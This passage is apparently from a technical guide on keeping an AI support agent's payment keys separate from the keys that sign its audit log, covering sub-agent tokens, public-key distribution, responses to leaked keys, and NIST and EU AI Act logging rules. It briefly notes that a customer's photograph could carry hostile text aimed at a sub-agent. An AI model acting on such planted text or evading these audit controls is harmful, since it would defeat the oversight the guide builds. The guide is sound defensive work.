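| Use | The gateway | The signer |
| Read the secret value | The gateway program | Nobody outside the signer or key service |
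| Stop its use in an emergency | Any employee on call | Any employee on call |
| Declare old records doubtful | Does not apply | The log administrator and the auditor together |
| Review who had access | The auditor | The auditor |

Any employee on call can stop either key because a false alarm does little harm. If somebody cancels the payment key by mistake, customers wait an hour for their refunds. Declaring the signing key stolen does more lasting damage, since it casts doubt on months of records and gives the shop an excuse to disown inconvenient ones.

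NIST prefers that no person be able to view a key, and wants logs to show every attempt to access one, including failed attempts. Those logs help investigators work out when a key could have been stolen and who could have been involved. They also discourage insiders, who know that their access can be traced. The log administrator shouldn't be able to edit the access records for the audit signing key, because the administrator is the person best placed to misuse that key and could otherwise remove the evidence.

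### Keys for agents and sub-agents

Suppose the shop adds a second agent that orders stock from suppliers. If both agents share one set of operational keys, the stock agent can issue refunds it has no reason to make, and cancelling a leaked key stops both agents. Separate keys let the shop give each agent only the permissions it needs and cancel one agent's access without stopping the other. They also let the suppliers and the payment company tell the agents apart in their own records.

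Sub-agents, which other agents start to do part of a task, are harder because they may exist for only a few seconds. The support agent might start one to examine a customer's photograph of the broken kettle. This sub-agent needs only to read order 1182, so the gateway can issue it a token that permits nothing else and expires after ten minutes. It should not inherit the support agent's permission to issue refunds, especially since the photograph could contain hostile text.

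Sub-agents should not have their own audit signing keys. Instead, the gateway can identify each sub-agent by its token and put the sub-agent's name in the record, which the signer then signs with the usual key. If the shop started 5,000 sub-agents a day and gave each one a signing key, it would have to keep more than 1.8 million public keys a year available to auditors. The sub-agents would also be signing records about themselves.

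Farley's format has a record type for the start and end of a sub-agent's work. The record can include the parent agent's session, so an auditor can trace the photograph check back to the conversation about the kettle. The shop should never reuse a sub-agent's name. NIST gives the example of a John Wilson who retires on a Friday and whose son of the same name joins on the Monday. The son needs a different identifier, or people may confuse the two in the records.

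The two main agents can each have an audit signing key, but if one signer holds both keys, an intruder there gets both. Separate signers limit the damage, but each needs its own log because a chain can have only one writer. Sahu leaves combining the logs to the verifier and forbids rewriting any lines to do so. The auditor's program can check each log separately and then sort copies of the records by time.

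### How verifiers get the public key

Farley forbids verifiers from relying on the public key in a record unless an independent source confirms it, because a forger can put their own key there. Without that confirmation, Farley considers a valid signature worse than none because it gives false assurance. The rule was added after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the problem.

Farley lists four acceptable sources, in order of preference:

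1. A list of keys at a web address that an independent authority ties to the signer, for example through the site's security certificate.
2. A decentralized identifier (DID) document, a public description of an identity and its keys that verifiers can authenticate by a published method.
3. A key that the verifier's operator has already saved in the program's settings.
4. A standard address on the signer's own website, if the verifier can confirm who owns the domain.

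For the shop, an entry in the published list might contain:

```
key id        support-audit-2026
purpose       audit records of the support agent
public key    64 characters
valid from    1 December 2026
valid until   30 November 2028
status        active
```

Farley recommends the validity dates, and the purpose line stops the auditor's program from accepting a login key in place of an audit signing key. The dates are not enough on their own, because a thief with an expired key can backdate records. NIST notes that a trusted timestamp can show that a signature was made while the key was valid. An external checkpoint can also show this.

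A website is a convenient place to publish the public key, but the shop controls the site, and an intruder might gain control of it too. The insurer should therefore save the key when it signs its contract with the shop, and question any later change to it. It should keep its copy with the records, because the shop may redesign its site or go out of business within the nine years.

Login systems can delete old public keys once nobody needs them to check a login. If an organization uses the same software to manage its audit keys, a routine cleanup could make two years of genuine records impossible to verify.

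The auditor's program also needs a different rule about the age of records. Farley recommends rejecting a record more than 24 hours old if somebody presents it as permission to act now. In an audit, that rule would reject nearly everything the auditor wanted to examine, so the program should report a record's age and let the auditor decide.

### If the payment key leaks

At 12:20, a customer emails the shop to say that its payment key is in a public GitHub project. The shop should respond in this order:

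1. **Cancel the key with the payment company.** The gateway holds new refunds until it has a replacement.
2. **Cancel anything the thief created with it.** Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* names new keys, accounts and role assignments as the usual ways for an intruder to keep access.
3. **Find out how the key leaked.** If an intruder is still in the gateway, they can copy the replacement too.
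4. **Create a new key, install it and release the held refunds.**
5. **Compare the log with the payment company's list.** The comparison should go back to the earliest time the key could have leaked.
6. **Remove the key from GitHub.** This can wait, because other people may already have copies and the cancelled key no longer works.

Help Net Security advises finding out which applications use a key before replacing it, to avoid causing an outage. The shop's inventory already shows that only the gateway uses the payment key. Even without an inventory, the shop should cancel a stolen payment key before checking what uses it. A thief who requests one 4000-cent refund a second takes 240,000 cents a minute, while a brief pause in refunds only annoys some customers.

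The audit signing key is unaffected, so the signer can keep working throughout. The signer's records help the shop separate the thief's refunds from the agent's.

### If the audit signing key leaks

Now suppose that a thief copied the audit signing key at 12:20 and the shop finds out at 15:00. The log began at 10:00 and contains 180,000 records. The payment key is safe, and no money is leaving the shop. The sequence is different:

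1. **Save the evidence.** The shop copies the log, the signer's access records and its count of signatures to storage that the signer's machine can't change. It also asks whoever holds the external checkpoints for copies.
2. **Stop signing with the old key and warn verifiers.** The gateway holds refunds and emails in the meantime.
3. **Set a cut-off.** The access records show that the theft happened no earlier than 12:20. The last checkpoint before then, from 12:19, covers 83,400 records.
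4. **Set up a clean signer with a new key and a new log.** The shop gives verifiers the new public key through a channel that doesn't depend on the old key. The thief could also use the old key to sign an announcement, and name a replacement key of their own.
5. **Publish a full revocation notice.** NIST says it should identify the key and give the date, time and reason. The shop adds the cut-off and the digest from the last trusted checkpoint.
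6. **Review the records signed with the old key.**

The old public key stays on the published list with the status "compromised". NIST permits people to go on checking old signatures with such a key, provided they fully understand the risk. The auditor can sort the records like this:

| Records signed with the old key | How the auditor should treat them |
|---|---|
| The first 83,400 | Accept them, since a checkpoint from before the theft covers them |
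| Later records that a checkpoint covers | Accept them if the thief had only a copy of the key; if the thief controlled the signer, check them against outside records |
| Any record that no checkpoint covers | Reject it unless outside evidence confirms it |

The shop cancels a stolen payment key first because the payment company can then refuse the thief's requests. With a stolen signing key, no company can block forged records before people read them. Each verifier has to learn of the theft and stop trusting new signatures, because the thief can keep producing them. The evidence that distinguishes real records from false ones may also be on a machine the thief can reach. If the shop rebuilt the signer before copying that evidence, it could destroy the access records that show when the theft happened.

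Saving the evidence should take minutes. If copying the whole log would take longer, the organization should save the latest checkpoint and access records, stop the signer, and then copy the rest.

A copy of the log held by an outside party may also be useful evidence. NIST describes a person who receives a signed message on day 1 and later learns that someone stole the signing key on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message because they had it before the theft. Others have less reason to trust it, since the recipient might have obtained the key and altered the message. So if a key is stolen, an insurer may trust the copy of the log it already had, but a court may not.

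If both keys leak from the same file, one employee can cancel the payment key while another saves the log. An employee working alone should cancel the payment key first, because it takes a minute and the thief may be spending money. NIST requires a written recovery plan that staff can find easily. The shop's plan should name who does each step and include the phone numbers of the payment company and the checkpoint holder.

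### A minimum arrangement and a stronger one

A team of three developers can't assign a different person to every role. It can still keep its operational keys out of the agent, keep its signing key out of both the agent and the gateway, and store its checkpoints somewhere it doesn't control. The second column below is for an agent whose mistakes could do serious harm, such as one that moves customers' savings.

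| Part of the system | Small team | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| Operational keys | In a gateway under its own user account, with a separate set for each agent and a daily spending limit | Short-lived tokens wherever services accept them, and a second person's approval for large payments |
| Audit signing key | In a signer under another user account, or in a key service that only the signer may use | In a key service under different administrators, or with an outside custodian that observes the actions |
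| Changes to the signer | One named employee, with an automatic alert to the shop's accountant | Two people, neither of whom can change the agent |
| Checkpoints | Every minute, to a store that the accountant controls | Every few seconds, with several independent witnesses |
| Copies of the log | One copy a day in another account | A continuous copy with another organization |
| Public key | On the shop's website, with copies to the accountant and insurer | Also saved in every verifier's settings, with witnesses for any change to the list |
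| Comparison with outside lists | Daily | Continuous, by a team that doesn't run the agent |
| Life of the signing key | One or two years | Three months, or forward-secure keys |
| If the signer fails | Hold refunds and emails | Hold every action |

In a small team, the same developer may administer the agent, the gateway and the signer. Separate user accounts won't stop that developer, or someone who steals their login, but the accountant's checkpoints still limit what either can rewrite. If the team has time for only one improvement after moving the keys, I would choose the outside checkpoints over a more expensive place to keep the signing key. They cost very little and also protect earlier records if the signer has a flaw.

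The stronger arrangement makes most sense when the agent's actions are hard to reverse and no outside company keeps its own record of them, such as when the agent decides which loan applicants to reject.

### What the rules require

US federal agencies choose security measures from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of controls with low, moderate and high baselines for systems of increasing importance. A private company such as the shop doesn't have to follow it unless a contract requires it.

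Control AU-9 applies at all three levels. Its text, in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires an organization to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and to send an alert when it detects any of these. An organization can satisfy the control without signing anything.

Two additions to AU-9 go further, and Open Security Architecture lists both as part of the high baseline:

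- AU-9(2) requires organizations to store audit records on a physically different system or component from the one under audit. According to *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, the purpose is to keep a break-in at the audited system from also compromising the records.
- AU-9(3) requires cryptographic protection of audit information. myctrl.tools' *AU-9(3) Cryptographic Protection* gives signed hashes as an example, because an organization can hand out the public key while keeping the private one secret. The control itself doesn't insist on signatures, so a MAC might also satisfy it.

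AU-10, also in the high baseline, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. The organization chooses which actions this covers. NIST's discussion of the control mentions digital signatures as one way to provide the evidence but doesn't require them.

AC-5, which applies at the moderate and high levels, requires an organization to identify duties that different people should perform and set access permissions to match. One of NIST's examples is not letting the staff who administer access control also administer audit functions. AC-5 doesn't mention keys, but it supports having different administrators for the payment key and the audit signing key.

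Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For certain biometric identification systems, they must at least include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention signatures or keys. Sahu observes that neither the Act nor ISO 24970, a standard for AI system logging, prescribes a shared record format that protects integrity.

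The obligation has not taken effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under the Act's Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that only handles kettle refunds probably falls into neither group.

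Booth and colleagues' February 2026 NIST paper deals most directly with agents, but it is a draft proposal for a demonstration project and sets no requirements. Booth and colleagues ask the public how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how agents can log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. They treat access and logging as separate topics and don't ask whether the two should use separate keys.

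| Rule | Signatures | Separate audit and operational keys |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9, basic control | Not required | Not required |
| AU-9(3), high baseline | One accepted method of required cryptographic protection | Not required |
| AU-10, high baseline | One accepted method | Not required |
| AC-5, moderate and high baselines | Not required | Not required, but different people must perform conflicting duties |
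| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Not required | Not required |
| Booth and colleagues | Asks for ideas on verifiable logs | Does not address it |

A federal agency running an agent at the high baseline would still find it hard to justify one shared key. It has to keep audit records on a different system, protect them cryptographically, and separate conflicting duties. If the audited system held the key that protects those records, an intruder who broke into it could forge them, which AU-9(2) is meant to prevent. NIST's key management guidance adds the general rule that each key should have one purpose. None of these rules explicitly requires separate keys, though, so for most private companies the reason to separate them is to have a log that other people can believe.
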